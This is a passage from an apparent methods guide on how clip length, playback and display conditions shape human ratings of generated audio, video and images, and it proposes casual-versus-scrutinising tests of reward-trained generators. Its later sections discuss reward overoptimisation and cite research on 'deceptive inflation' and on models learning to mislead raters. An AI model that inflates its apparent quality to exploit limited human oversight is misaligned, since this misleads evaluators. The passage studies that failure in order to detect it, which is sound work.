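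Public speech and music arenas face the same problem on a larger scale, because a web page can't reliably detect whether a visitor is wearing headphones. Unless an arena asks visitors about their equipment or runs a screening test, its votes may come from people using a mix of studio headphones, single earbuds and phone speakers. An auditor can check for either safeguard by voting a few times. If the page allows downloads, the auditor can also measure the loudness of 20 or 30 pairs of clips. If one generator is consistently 2 dB louder than its rivals, volume may explain part of its rank.

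## Choosing clip length and playback for audio and video

Even with good headphones in a quiet room, a rater can miss a fault by stopping before it occurs. A song may lose its tune in the third minute, a synthetic narrator may gradually start to sound like a different person, and a character's face may change when a video cuts to a new shot. To judge whether a voice has drifted, raters also need to hear how it sounded earlier.

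Four things can come between the rater and the complete work.

| What happens | Example | What raters can miss | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experimenter cuts the clip | The first 20 seconds of a song | Later faults, structure, the ending | Length of the excerpt and the original; how the position was chosen |
| The rater stops early | A vote after 12 seconds of a three-minute song | The same, but a different part for each vote | Portion played, for every item |
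| The item appears as a still or preview | One frame of a video | Flicker, movement, sound, changes between shots | Which frame or segment |
| The player alters the item | A muted, looped, sped-up or recompressed clip | Depends on the change | Player settings and file format |

### Faults that arrive late

The clearest measurements come from speech generators. *Speaking Longer Than Learned* (2026) tests a generator called VoXtream2 on 281 passages, some of them minutes long. Its speech got worse as the passages went on, and a ten-second test clip would have missed nearly all of the decline. In the first ten seconds, a transcription program found errors in 2.7 per cent of the words. Between 40 and 50 seconds, it found errors in 11.2 per cent, and the rate stayed high after that. Similarity to the intended speaker fell from 0.760 to 0.695 over the same period and kept falling.

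Other faults are brief. *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech* (2026) describes short spans of unstable voice that the average similarity over a whole recording does not reveal. Some faults appear very late in a recording. *MOSS-TTS Technical Report* (2026) tested speech up to about an hour long and found that the voice collapsed near the end in one group of long recordings and began to drift after only a few minutes in another.

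Some generators deteriorate faster than others over a long clip, so clip length can change how they compare. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026), people rated spoken conversations with three systems minute by minute. Ratings of PersonaPlex and Raon-SpeechChat fell over the session, while those of MiniCPM-o 4.5 stayed above 4. In the automatic scores reported in *MagpieTTS-LF* (2026), VibeVoice deteriorated most over long passages, but XTTS scored lowest for naturalness overall.

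Short clips can also make a system seem worse than it is. *A Comprehensive Objective Evaluation of Modern Text-to-Speech for Turkish* (2026) found that a system called Chatterbox did badly on nearly every automatic measure when the text was short, but recovered on longer texts. It also found that a system can keep the same voice but sound less natural as the speech goes on, so raters need to judge voice consistency and naturalness separately.

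### The chance of reaching a fault

Suppose that a fault starts at a uniformly random point in a 30-second clip and lasts to the end. A rater who hears only the first 10 seconds meets it if it starts within them, which has a probability of

10 / 30 = 1/3

For a three-minute song, the probability is 10/180, or one in eighteen. More raters don't help, because they all stop at the same place.

If the software picks a random 10 seconds of the 30-second clip, the excerpt ends between 10 and 30 seconds into the clip, and at 20 seconds on average. The fault has to start before the excerpt ends, so the probability that the excerpt includes it rises to 20/30. The result is different for a momentary glitch, such as a single click.

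| What the rater hears | Fault that lasts to the end | Momentary glitch |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 seconds | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Random 10 seconds | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Last 10 seconds | 1 | 1/3 |
| First 5 and last 5 seconds | 1 | 1/3 |
| Everything | 1 | 1 |

A fault that starts in the last half-second may be too short to notice, so the true figures are slightly lower. Playing only the last 10 seconds also works poorly for detecting a change of voice, because the rater has no earlier speech to compare it with. Playing the beginning and then the end provides that comparison.

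The effect on a win rate can be large. In the earlier example of attractive but faulty outputs, 60 per cent of raters chose system A if they hadn't noticed its fault and 30 per cent if they had. If every clip from A has a lasting fault and everyone who reaches it notices, A wins

2/3 × 60% + 1/3 × 30% = 50%

of comparisons based on the first 10 seconds. It wins only 30 per cent when raters hear the whole clip.

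### Sentences and paragraphs

Speech researchers commonly test one sentence at a time. Clark, Silen and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Long-form Text-to-Speech*, compared this with testing longer passages. They used 103 news paragraphs, averaging three sentences each, both as recordings of real speech and in a synthetic voice that produced each sentence separately. Raters scored the naturalness of isolated sentences and whole paragraphs from 1 to 5, and each item received eight ratings.

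The real speech scored slightly higher in paragraphs than in isolated sentences, but the synthetic voice scored lower. A test on single sentences alone would therefore have made the synthetic voice seem closer to a human reader. Clark and colleagues suggest that the worst moment in a passage may lower the score for the whole passage, or that longer items demand more of raters. The second explanation seems weaker, because the paragraphs of real speech demanded as much of raters and didn't score lower.

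Sentence scores also predicted paragraph scores poorly. The correlation was 0.30 for the average of a paragraph's sentences and only 0.09 for its first sentence. Even the best predictor, the score of the highest-rated sentence, accounted for only 12 per cent of the variation. These figures come from one voice of fairly even quality, and rating noise lowers such correlations, so they don't show how well sentence tests would rank different voices.

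In a third version, raters heard one or two sentences as context and then scored how appropriate the next one was. Synthetic sentences scored higher after synthetic context than alone, and lowest after real speech. In dialogues, synthetic turns scored 3.8 to 4.0 in isolation and 4.3 to 4.4 after another synthetic speaker. Raters apparently compared each sentence with the quality of what came before it. The change from rating naturalness to rating appropriateness may also have contributed, so these scores can't replace ordinary naturalness ratings. A study that uses context should take it from the system under test and say so.

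Clark and colleagues recommend combining several tests. Similarly, in *Long-Context Speech Synthesis with Context-Aware Memory* (2025), listeners rated 20 samples of about 15 seconds for naturalness and expressiveness, and 10 samples of about a minute for consistent style and timbre. Cooper and colleagues want the test to fit the intended use of the voice. For an audiobook, that surely means clips longer than a sentence, but their minimum reporting list omits clip length.

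### What a short piece of music conveys

People recognise and judge music quickly. In *Scanning the Dial* (Gjerdingen and Perrott, 2008), listeners sorted commercial recordings into ten genres and did better than chance with quarter-second clips. The genres they chose at that length matched their choices for three-second clips 44 per cent of the time.

Listeners decide almost as quickly whether they like a piece of music. In *Rapid Timing of Musical Aesthetic Judgments* (Belfi, Kasdan and colleagues, 2018), they needed to hear about 500 milliseconds of an unfamiliar clip, or 750 of a familiar one, for their ratings to match those of a 10-second excerpt (Missouri S&T Magazine, *Trust your gut … and your ear*). They judged electronica and jazz faster than classical music. When people rated 60-second excerpts continuously, their ratings of the pieces they liked most and least separated within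 three seconds. Because the shortest clips were compared with 10-second excerpts, the match doesn't show how listeners would rate a piece in its third minute.

Medical Xpress (2023) reports on a later study that found a very strong correlation between liking an excerpt and liking the entire song. Familiarity doesn't fully explain this, since participants recognised only about a fifth of the songs. Clips predicted song ratings least well, though still far better than chance, when people didn't recognise them and heard them before the song. This case is the closest to generated music, which nobody has heard before. Listeners also recognise emotion quickly. *Emotion in Motion* cites an experiment in which people grouped one-second excerpts by emotion much as others grouped excerpts of up to 250 seconds.

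This evidence supports using short excerpts to measure general appeal, but not to find faults. A commercial recording rarely drifts out of key or stops in the middle of a word, so its opening is a fair guide to the rest, but a generated song may be less consistent.

### Ratings of full songs

*SongEval* (Yao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of 2,399 full-length songs, nearly all of them generated, with an average length of 3.5 minutes. Four musically trained annotators scored each song from 1 to 5 on coherence, memorability, natural breathing and phrasing, clarity of structure, and overall musicality. Coherence and clarity of structure cannot be judged from a song's opening alone, because coherence covers continuity from the introduction to the ending, and clarity of structure concerns whether verses, choruses and other sections are recognisable and follow logically.

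Yao and colleagues told raters to hear the full song before scoring it. The protocol doesn't mention any lock on the sliders, so full playback may not have been enforced. They also acknowledge that the five scores overlap, because people tend to hear a song as a whole.

*The ICASSP 2026 Automatic Song Aesthetics Evaluation Challenge* (2026) describes test songs chosen to separate qualities such as memorability and coherence. A memorable song with low coherence, for example, is useful for checking raters as well as automatic measures. Raters who give it a high coherence score are probably rating the tune or haven't listened for long enough. Full songs still have no common evaluation procedure, and *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) calls for one that reports lyrics, vocals, arrangement and structure separately.

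### Listening time in music arenas

*Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes a public site where users enter a prompt, hear two generated tracks and vote. They can vote only after listening to four seconds of each track. The site stores the time of every play and pause, so researchers can calculate how long a user listened. It can't record jumps within a track, so researchers can't be sure which part the user heard.

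In the published example of such a log, a user compared a 192-second song with a 30-second one. Subtracting the play times from the pause times shows that the user played about 49 seconds of the long song, or a quarter of it, and all of the short one. The user preferred the long song and commented that the other was shorter. The site hides track lengths to prevent bias, but listeners can still tell how long a track is if they reach the end.

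Playback order affects how long people listen, too. In slides also titled *Music Arena*, Chiang, Saito and colleagues (2025) report that the median listening time was three times as long for the first track as for the second. Someone who hears 30 seconds of the first track and 10 of the second is much more likely to notice a late fault in the first. Over many votes, randomising the order stops this from favouring one system, but late faults in second tracks still go largely unheard.

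Artificial Analysis' *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology* sets a higher minimum of 10 seconds per track and counts only votes from its own vetted evaluators. The stated purpose of the minimum is to capture the overall output instead of a first impression, but tracks last about three minutes, so an evaluator can vote after hearing 6 per cent of one. Developers rely on the resulting ranks. For instance, *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026) presents fourth place on this leaderboard as its subjective evaluation. That rank may well reflect sound quality and appeal, but without listening times, readers can't tell whether it also reflects musical structure.

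### When raters stop early

*CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) recorded how long 31 annotators played the music in 4,027 paired comparisons. The median playing time was 13.5 seconds per track and the mean was 22.8, while the tracks had a median length of 30 seconds and a mean of 69. Playing time correlated only weakly with track length (0.28). It also included replays, so annotators sometimes heard less of a track than its playing time suggests.

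Ma and colleagues consider the median listening time of 13.5 seconds long enough for a meaningful choice. It probably was for many pairs, since one track may be plainly better from the start. But the instructions asked annotators to consider structural progression, and an example comment in them mentions an unstable rhythm at 0:20. An annotator who played only the first 13.5 seconds would not have heard it.

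Some raters stop listening early because they have already heard a bad fault, so a short listen doesn't prove that a vote was careless. As with optional zoom, this also means that comparing votes after short and long listens won't show how the extra time affects them.

The same researchers also varied how much music their reward model received. It scored the first 10 seconds, successive 10-second pieces (averaging the scores), or the first 120 seconds. The table shows how often the model agreed with Music Arena votes in each case.

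| Track length | Pairs | First 10 seconds | Average of pieces | First 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–30 seconds | 119 | 72.3% | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| 30–60 seconds | 88 | 53.4% | 48.9% | 53.4% |
| 60–120 seconds | 531 | 64.2% | 75.7% | 81.1% |
| Over 120 seconds | 600 | 59.5% | 67.0% | 67.3% |

For tracks over a minute long, predictions from the opening were clearly worse. The 120-second version has an advantage because it matches the model's training, but averaging short pieces also beat the opening by 7 to 12 points, so the later music must have carried information.

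The pattern was weaker in the researchers' own dataset. On tracks over 120 seconds, the first two minutes predicted votes on how well the music matched its prompt 70.8 per cent of the time, compared with 66.9 per cent for the opening. For musicality votes on the same tracks, the opening did slightly better, at 76.0 per cent against 73.7. With 154 pairs, the first difference is about six votes and the second three or four. The opening may have predicted votes so well because the annotators had often heard little more of the track.

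A generator could end every four-minute song in noise without losing any reward from a model trained on such votes, because the votes contain little information about late faults and the model receives only the first 120 seconds of each song. Similarly, an image model with a 224-pixel input never receives a fine grid.

### Stills, loops and other changes to video

A single frame can show composition, colour and a malformed hand, but not flicker, a foot sliding across the floor, or a coat that changes colour between shots. People who vote on stills are therefore judging a video generator only on its individual images. A preview of the first few seconds adds movement but usually leaves out the later shots.

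Looping gives short clips more scrutiny than long ones. In 30 seconds, a rater sees a five-second clip six times and a ten-second clip three times. Raters may also mistake the jump from the last frame to the first for a fault, or favor a clip that happens to loop smoothly. Muting removes speech and music and hides any mismatch between lips and voice. Faster playback leaves faults visible for less time, and the processing that keeps a voice at its normal pitch can make it sound metallic.

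Playing a video at a reduced frame rate can hide a fault. If a generator makes every second frame slightly darker in a 24-frame-per-second clip, the picture flickers 12 times a second. A player that skips alternate frames shows only the lighter ones or only the darker ones, so the flicker disappears. The screen's refresh rate can also make motion slightly uneven, which raters may blame on the generator. On a screen that refreshes 60 times a second, each frame of the same clip should last 2.5 refreshes, so the player typically alternates between two and three.

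Recompressing video can smooth away fine noise and add blocks or smearing. If the player lowers the quality on slow connections, two raters may see different versions of the same clip. Serving everyone the same fixed file avoids this. Artificial Analysis similarly converts every music track to an MP3 at 320 kilobits per second, a high rate that should preserve most audible faults.

Leaderboards don't make clip length or playback settings obvious. Arena, which runs public comparisons of AI systems, releases leaderboard data for text-to-video, image-to-video and video editing. An auditor should record the clip length, resolution, sound and looping on the voting page. The dataset also includes past rankings, so if the player's settings change, the auditor can check whether the rankings shifted at that date.

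### Sampling excerpts and logging playback

Raters need to play the whole clip when they are judging its structure, consistency or ending, or when their votes will train a reward model for long outputs. Full playback is also a sensible default for clips of up to about 30 seconds, because it takes little time. The software should keep the vote locked until the rater has played everything at normal speed, then allow replays.

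Excerpts are adequate for rating sound quality and general appeal if they are drawn from the whole length of the piece. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) limited playback to the first 20 seconds of a section, so no rating reflected later faults. *RISE* (2025), a study of transitions in workout music, took 10-second clips from random parts of songs and placed each transition between two and eight seconds into the clip, so listeners always heard some music on both sides. Placing clips around a transition works when the researcher knows where the possible fault is.

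When the position is unknown, it is reasonable to play one excerpt from the beginning, one from a random point in the middle and one from the end, in that order. Excerpts from competing systems should come from the same relative positions. Raters should know that they are hearing excerpts, and a short fade at each cut will stop them from mistaking it for a generator fault. Automatic measures can also help find suspicious passages. In *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech*, the researchers listened to the passages that scored lowest on one such measure and heard real changes of speaker or severe distortion. Excerpts picked this way show a system at its worst, so their ratings should go in a separate column from those of random excerpts.

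The log should store positions within the clip as well as clock times. Suppose that a rater plays a 60-second track from 0 to 20 seconds, jumps back and plays from 10 to 25. The total playing time is 35 seconds, but the distinct portion is

25 / 60 ≈ 42%

because 10 seconds were a repeat. A useful record for each item contains the distinct portion, the furthest point reached, the number of replays, the speed, whether the sound was on and whether the page stayed visible. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) starts playback at an assigned position, lets people continue as long as they like, and records how often they play each clip. Adding the stopping positions would show how much they heard.

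### Fatigue and cost

Full playback is slow and expensive. Hearing both tracks in 100 pairs of three-minute songs takes 10 hours, against 33 minutes for 10 seconds of each. The trained listeners in *Efficient Long-Sequence Diffusion Modeling for Symbolic Music Generation* (2026) each judged 20 clips of about 150 seconds per model, or 50 minutes of music for every model on every dataset. SongEval paid annotators $5 per song, which at four ratings per song comes to about $48,000. Tired raters may also stop listening while the music plays, which a playback log cannot show.

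Cutting clips short is often sensible. *How Close to the Theme* (2026) measured how similar generated game music was to a given theme, and stopped every clip after 10 seconds so that one session could hold 30 comparisons. Each comparison had three clips, so a session included 15 minutes of music even without replays. Ten seconds of music can convey resemblance fairly well.

For broader questions, a study can play excerpts of all 100 pairs to one group of raters and a random 20 pairs in full to another. Playing those 20 pairs once takes two hours, or half an hour each for four people who hear five pairs apiece. Several people should rate each pair, which multiplies the total listening time, but the total remains far below that of playing all 100 pairs in full. If late faults turn up often in the 20, the excerpt scores are too generous and the designer should extend full playback to the rest.

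## Rating the same outputs under casual and scrutinising presentation

Researchers can compare two presentation conditions, for example by playing some pairs of songs in excerpts and others in full. The same approach can test whether reward training has improved a generator's outputs or only made them seem better at a glance. Raters judge outputs from before and after training, some under casual presentation and others under scrutinising presentation. If they prefer the trained generator's outputs under casual presentation but the earlier outputs under scrutiny, the trained generator's advantage depends on people not looking or listening closely.

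### Setting up the comparison

1. Save the starting model and several checkpoints, which are copies of the generator from different points in training. Some should come from before its pictures begin to deteriorate and some from after. Wang and colleagues saw this happen earlier with HPSv2 as the reward than with UnifiedReward, so step numbers from another study are a poor guide.
2. Choose about 200 prompts that training did not use. Generate one output for each prompt from every checkpoint, with the same random start, and keep them all. The *CSFlow* study dropped pictures with structural faults before its preference vote, but here those faults are part of what the experiment has to measure.
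3. Pair each checkpoint's output with the starting model's output for the same prompt, in random left-right order. A fixed opponent keeps the win rates comparable. In *Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* (2026), each system instead met an opponent sampled from two others, so the win rates don't describe one head-to-head contest.
4. Before anyone votes, write down the settings of both conditions, the main comparison, and the smallest gap in win rate that would matter.
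5. Recruit people who own both a phone and a computer. Once they have agreed to take part, assign each person to a condition at random.
6. Collect both sets of votes over the same days. Finkelstein, Camp and Clark (2023), in *Importance of Human Factors in Text-To-Speech Evaluations*, found that the selection of raters and changes in individual raters over time both add variation that a standard confidence interval leaves out.
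7. Subtract the trained model's scrutinising win rate from its casual one.

The table gives possible settings for a pair of outputs.

| Medium | Casual | Scrutinising |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Phone; each picture 3 cm wide; 3 seconds for the pair | Monitor; one image pixel per screen pixel; at least 10 seconds for the pair; zoom |
| Video | Phone; muted; first 5 seconds of each clip | Monitor; complete clips with sound; pause and replay |
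| Audio | Phone speaker; first 10 seconds of each clip | Headphones, confirmed by a screening test; complete clips; replay |

These conditions differ in several settings at once, so a gap in ratings can't be attributed to size or time alone. That is acceptable for a first test because, if a gap appears, smaller experiments can vary one setting at a time.

People may abandon the slower task more often. If only the keenest raters finish it, the two groups are no longer alike despite random assignment, so the report should give the number of raters who started and finished in each condition.

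With five checkpoints, 200 prompts and five votes per pair, each condition needs 5,000 votes. Casual rating takes about 8 hours in total at 6 seconds a vote, and scrutinising rating takes about 28 hours at 20 seconds a vote.

### Control pairs

Three sorts of control pair, mixed in with the others, help to interpret the result.

| Control pair | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Clean picture and a copy with a faint fault | More votes for the clean picture under scrutiny than in the casual condition |
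| Clean picture and a copy with a gross fault | Nearly all votes for the clean picture in both conditions |
| Two outputs of the starting model for the same prompt | No systematic gap between conditions |

The faint faults show whether raters can see more in one condition than in the other. If the clean picture wins 51 per cent of casual votes and 80 per cent of scrutinising votes, the conditions differ in this way. If it wins 51 and 52 per cent, either the larger display doesn't reveal the fault or people don't mind it. Asking a few raters afterwards to point out the difference would show which explanation is right.

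Planted faults should resemble those that training produces. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), for example, a trained generator put garbled lettering on a napkin although the prompt asked for no text. Adding similar lettering to a clean picture would make a realistic control. Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs contain real generator artefacts, but the pictures in each pair also differ in other ways, so a rater could reasonably prefer the faulty one.

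For the equal pairs, the researcher generates two batches from the starting model, labels one "trained", and runs the full analysis, expecting a gap of zero. If the interval clearly excludes zero, the cause may be chance, software that mixed up the labels, or an analysis that underestimates the noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same checks for changes in chatbots' behaviour, with a null test on two samples of one model and positive controls whose effect is known.

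### Separating the display from the instructions

Telling raters to look for faults can change the result even if the display stays the same. If the scrutinising group also sees a larger picture, any difference between the groups could come from the instruction, the picture size or both.

Gutierrez, Oplustil-Gallegos and Lai (2021), in *Location, Location*, tested this with synthetic speech. In one test, listeners heard audiobook sentences and rated how natural the speaker sounded. In another, listeners saw examples of intonation errors, clicked on any wrongly intoned words in the same set of sentences, and then rated how natural the intonation was. The FastPitch system's lead over the Ophelia system fell from 1.43 points on a five-point scale (3.90 against 2.47) to 0.32 (3.61 against 3.29). Ophelia's rating rose in the second test, apparently because its main problem was sound quality and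 listeners were now attending to intonation. The second test both added the search for errors and changed the rating question, so the study doesn't separate their effects.

Changing the question can also reverse a result, as it did in the Rapidata study. In the Adv-GRPO study, the generator trained on PickScore with that method beat its starting model on aesthetics in 72.6 per cent of comparisons, but Mao and colleagues report that its image quality got worse. The experts answered both questions about the same pictures on the same page.

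The answer format can also change which generator scores higher. In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people judge how well pictures from four generators matched their prompts. On one set of prompts, Imagen had a lower average score than Stable Diffusion 1.5 when people gave a single overall rating (0.60 against 0.67), but a higher one when they answered separate questions about the content (0.84 against 0.76).

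A two-by-two design tests all four combinations of display and instruction, which separates the effect of one from the effect of the other. Raters in every condition answer the same final question, "Which picture do you prefer?" The figures below are invented win rates for a trained generator against its starting model.

| | No mention of faults | Told to look for faults first |
|---|---|---|
| Casual display | 62% | 58% |
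| Scrutinising display | 44% | 38% |

Switching from the casual display to the large screen lowers the win rate by 18 points when the instructions don't mention faults. Asking raters to look for faults lowers it by 4 points on the casual display. Both changes together lower it by 24 points, 2 more than the sum, perhaps because people who look for faults find more of them on a large screen. A study that ran only the top-left and bottom-right cells would report the 24-point gap, and readers would probably attribute all of it to the display.

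If the budget allows only two groups, both should get the neutral instruction, so that the result shows what people notice without prompting when they have a good view.

### Separate groups or the same raters

When each rater sees only one condition, their votes cannot be affected by what they learned in the other. However, differences between the groups add noise, so the study needs many raters.

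Having the same people rate in both conditions removes much of that noise, but the order of the sessions then matters. Someone who has just seen fused fingers at full size will probably check the hands in the next thumbnail, so the casual session has to come first. Raters are then always more practised and more tired in the scrutinising session, which could also change their votes.

If raters see the same pairs under both conditions, some will remember their earlier choice and stick to it, which makes the gap between casual and scrutinising ratings look smaller. Others may judge better because they have seen the pair before. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) let each person see a question only once to avoid this second effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a study of written answers and computer programs.

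Raters don't have to see the same outputs twice if the prompts are divided between the two conditions. Half the raters see prompts 1 to 100 casually and prompts 101 to 200 under scrutiny, and the other half have the two sets swapped. Everyone does the casual session first. Researchers can measure the effect of order with an extra group that does two casual sessions. If the trained model's win rate falls from 62 to 59 per cent between that group's sessions, about 3 points of the drop in the main groups probably come from practice or fatigue.

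Using separate groups of raters for the two presentations is better for the main test because it requires fewer assumptions. Having the same raters judge both is useful when suitable raters are scarce, as trained listeners often are.

### The interaction model

For scores on single items, the experiment corresponds to a simple model:

rating = m + S + C + I + e

Here m is the overall average, S is the effect of the system, C is the effect of the condition, I is their interaction, and e is error, which covers everything else that makes ratings differ.

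The invented phone and monitor scores from the first section show how the terms work. System A scored 4.2 on the phone and 3.3 on the monitor, and system B scored 3.8 and 3.7. The overall average is 3.75, and each system also averages 3.75 across the two conditions, so S is zero for both. Scores are 0.25 above average on the phone and 0.25 below on the monitor, which gives C. For system A on the phone, that leaves

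I = 4.2 − 3.75 − 0 − 0.25 = 0.2

On the monitor, the interaction is −0.2 for A and +0.2 for B. A researcher who pooled the two conditions would report a tie and miss that the ranking reverses between them.

Paired votes make the calculation easier, because C drops out and a change in win rate between conditions measures the interaction directly.

The size of an interaction depends partly on whether it is measured in percentage points or odds. A fall from 90 to 80 per cent and a fall from 60 to 50 per cent are both 10 points. In odds, the first is a fall from 9 to 4 and the second from 1.5 to 1, so the first is larger. A change from above 50 per cent to below it is a reversal on either scale.

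### Worked win rates and intervals

In an invented study, the trained model wins 620 of 1,000 casual votes and 440 of 1,000 scrutinising votes. The gap is 18 percentage points. If every vote were independent, its standard error would be

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000 + 0.44 × 0.56 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 points. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 14 to 22 points.

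But the votes aren't independent. With five votes on each of 200 prompts, the five people who judge the same two foxes will tend to agree, because one fox is better drawn. If the correlation between votes on the same prompt is 0.2, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8

The interval widens by the square root of 1.8, or about 1.34, and now runs from about 12 to 24 points.

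This calculation treats the prompts in the two conditions as unrelated, but both conditions use the same prompts. If the trained model's fox is unusually good, it will probably do well in both conditions, and that variation cancels when one win rate is subtracted from the other. The true interval may therefore be narrower. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for standard errors that account for pairing and clusters.

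Resampling gives a confidence interval for the gap between the two conditions without a formula. A program draws 200 prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the votes on each prompt from both conditions, and recalculates the gap. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. *Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* used this method for its win rates, with 200 prompts and three votes per pair.

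Votes from the same rater are also related, since one person may always favour strong colours. In *MOS vs. AB*, Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023) repeated a year's sample of speech tests and compared the two sets of results. The results differed 1.67 times as much as ordinary standard errors predicted in paired tests, and 2.83 times as much in MOS tests. Resampling listeners together with all their ratings removed most of the discrepancy. If the factor of 1.67 applied to the invented study, the first interval would widen to about 11 to 25 points. For tests in which several people rate each item, Camp and colleagues suggest a mixed-effects model, which estimates variation between listeners and between items separately.

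Adding prompts narrows the margin of error more than adding votes on the same prompts. With 200 prompts, doubling the votes on each from five to ten narrows the margin only from 5.8 points to 5.1, because the design effect rises to 2.8. Keeping five votes and doubling the prompts to 400 narrows it to 4.1.

### Inattention and changed judgement

Some raters will click at random, especially in a dull task. If k is the share of votes cast at random, then

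observed rate = (1 − k) × true rate + k/2

With k at 30 per cent, a true win rate of 62 per cent appears as 58.4 and one of 44 per cent appears as 45.8. Both move towards 50. Subtracting a half from each side of the formula shows why they can't cross it:

observed rate − 1/2 = (1 − k) × (true rate − 1/2)

Since 1 − k is never negative, careless voting can't make a losing model appear to win. If careful raters would choose the trained model 44 per cent of the time on either display, careless voting in the casual condition could raise that to 50 per cent at most, so it couldn't produce a figure of 62 per cent.

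The pairs with gross faults can be used to estimate k, the share of votes cast at random. If attentive raters always choose the clean picture and the casual group chooses it 90 per cent of the time, then k is 20 per cent. At that level, an observed win rate of 62 per cent corresponds to a true rate of 65 per cent, so inattention would be hiding part of the gap.

The rule assumes that inattentive votes are random and equally common for all prompts. A bored rater who always picks the brighter picture isn't voting at random, and could push a win rate across 50 per cent. Inattention that differs greatly between prompts could do the same. For example, the trained model might truly win 70 per cent of votes on portraits and 18 per cent on posters, an average of 44 per cent across equal numbers of each. If raters attend to every portrait but vote at random on 90 per cent of the posters, the measured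 win rate rises to 46.8 per cent on posters and 58.4 per cent overall. Such an extreme difference in attention is unlikely, and putting obvious faults in both portraits and posters would reveal it.

A rater can study a thumbnail carefully, still miss a fault, and choose the picture for its colours. Suppose that 65 per cent of attentive raters choose the trained model when they miss its fault and 30 per cent when they notice it. If 9 per cent notice it on the phone and 60 per cent on the monitor, the model's win rate is about 62 per cent on the phone and 44 per cent on the monitor.

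### Reading the outcomes

| Outcome | Casual win rate | Scrutinising win rate | Support for overoptimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | 62% | 61% | None, but doesn't rule it out |
| Shrinking lead | 62% | 55% | Weak |
| Reversal | 62% | 44% | Moderate |
| Gap that grows over training | Holds steady or rises | Rises, then falls | Strong, if the reward score keeps rising |

An observed gap of 1 point doesn't prove that the conditions are equivalent. With 1,000 votes per condition and the same prompt correlation, the interval would run from about −5 to 7. If the researcher had decided beforehand that gaps under 5 points were too small to matter, this result couldn't rule out a larger one. Narrowing the interval to ±3 points would take about 3,700 votes per condition, on 740 prompts.

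Opposite gaps can also cancel out when averaged across prompts. Under scrutiny, a trained generator might do worse on posters, where people can now read the garbled text, and better on landscapes with fine texture. Similarly, in the post-training study with the napkin, two versions of the generator had similar overall win rates but did well on different prompts. An AI model judged those comparisons, but averages of human judgments can hide the same kind of difference, so evaluators should also report the gap by type of prompt.

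Training on the reward can lower quality without producing a gap in win rate between the casual and scrutinising conditions. If it introduces an obvious fault that people dislike, such as severe oversaturation, the trained model's win rate will fall by a similar amount in both conditions, even as its reward score rises.

A lead can shrink under scrutiny for reasons other than closer attention. Raters may have tired during the longer task and voted at random more often. To reduce a true 62 per cent to 55, however, about 58 per cent of the scrutinising votes would have to be random, which would be easy to detect from the gross-fault pairs. Judgements may also vary more when people have more to consider. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025) found that raters agreed less about artefacts and style than about other attributes of generated images, and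 attributed this to raters often marking those two questions as not relevant, which left fewer ratings. If raters see the faults but weigh them differently from one another, the win rate can move closer to 50 without any change in the average person's attention.

Random voting can't easily explain a reversal, so people's judgements must have changed, though not necessarily because of a fault. Strong contrast may make a small picture stand out but look harsh when it fills a monitor, or the starting model's pictures may have fine texture that is visible only on the larger display. After the preference vote, raters can mark the area that decided their choice. If most of the marks fall on fused fingers or garbled text, faults are the likely cause.

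A single reversal also involves only two points in training, but detecting overoptimisation requires several checkpoints. The next invented example compares every checkpoint with the starting model.

| Training step | Reward score | Casual win rate | Scrutinising win rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 22.0 | 54% | 54% | 0 |
| 80 | 22.5 | 59% | 57% | 2 |
| 160 | 23.0 | 62% | 51% | 11 |
| 240 | 23.4 | 62% | 44% | 18 |

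Training improves the pictures up to step 80 under both casual and scrutinising presentation. After that, the reward score continues to rise and casual raters notice no decline, but the win rate under scrutiny falls by 13 points. Comparing pictures from steps 80 and 240 directly, under scrutiny, would check this decline without relying on each checkpoint's results against the starting model.

A growing gap between the casual and scrutinising win rates would be weaker evidence on its own. Pictures usually differ more from the starting model's as training continues, so any difference between the conditions may grow too. If the casual win rate rose from 54 to 75 per cent and the scrutinising one from 54 to 65, the gap would reach 10 points. The casual votes would be exaggerating the gains, but careful raters would still be seeing steady improvement.

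There is a theoretical reason to expect the harmful pattern when the votes behind a reward came from people with a limited view. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse training on the preferences of people who observe only part of what a system does. Let G be the true value of an output and G_obs the value that a person would expect from what they observed. The overestimation error is

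E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

Training on these people's preferences favours high G_obs. Lang and colleagues prove that, when the same output always gives the same observation, the resulting system is either truly optimal or shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. In deceptive inflation, the system makes people overestimate its results more, though the definition requires no intent. In overjustification, it sacrifices true value to make its good work more visible. An image generator might do this by exaggerating texture until it shows up in a thumbnail, which makes the picture harsh at full size.

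The proof concerns the end point of ideal training with unlimited comparisons, so it doesn't show when the gap should appear or that it must widen steadily. It also assumes that the person has a fixed idea of value and lacks only information, but people may want different things from a picture in a feed than from one on a wall.

Even a clear rise and fall in one training run could be due to chance. A second run with the same reward would show whether the pattern repeats, and a run with a different reward would show whether it is specific to the first reward. Both runs need only a few checkpoints, around the points where the first run rose and fell.

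### The nearest published experiments

No published study appears to have asked people to compare reward-trained checkpoints of an image, video or audio generator under both casual and scrutinising presentation. KonX varied the size of photographs, and Kamali and colleagues varied how long people saw generated images, but neither compared a generator before and after reward training.

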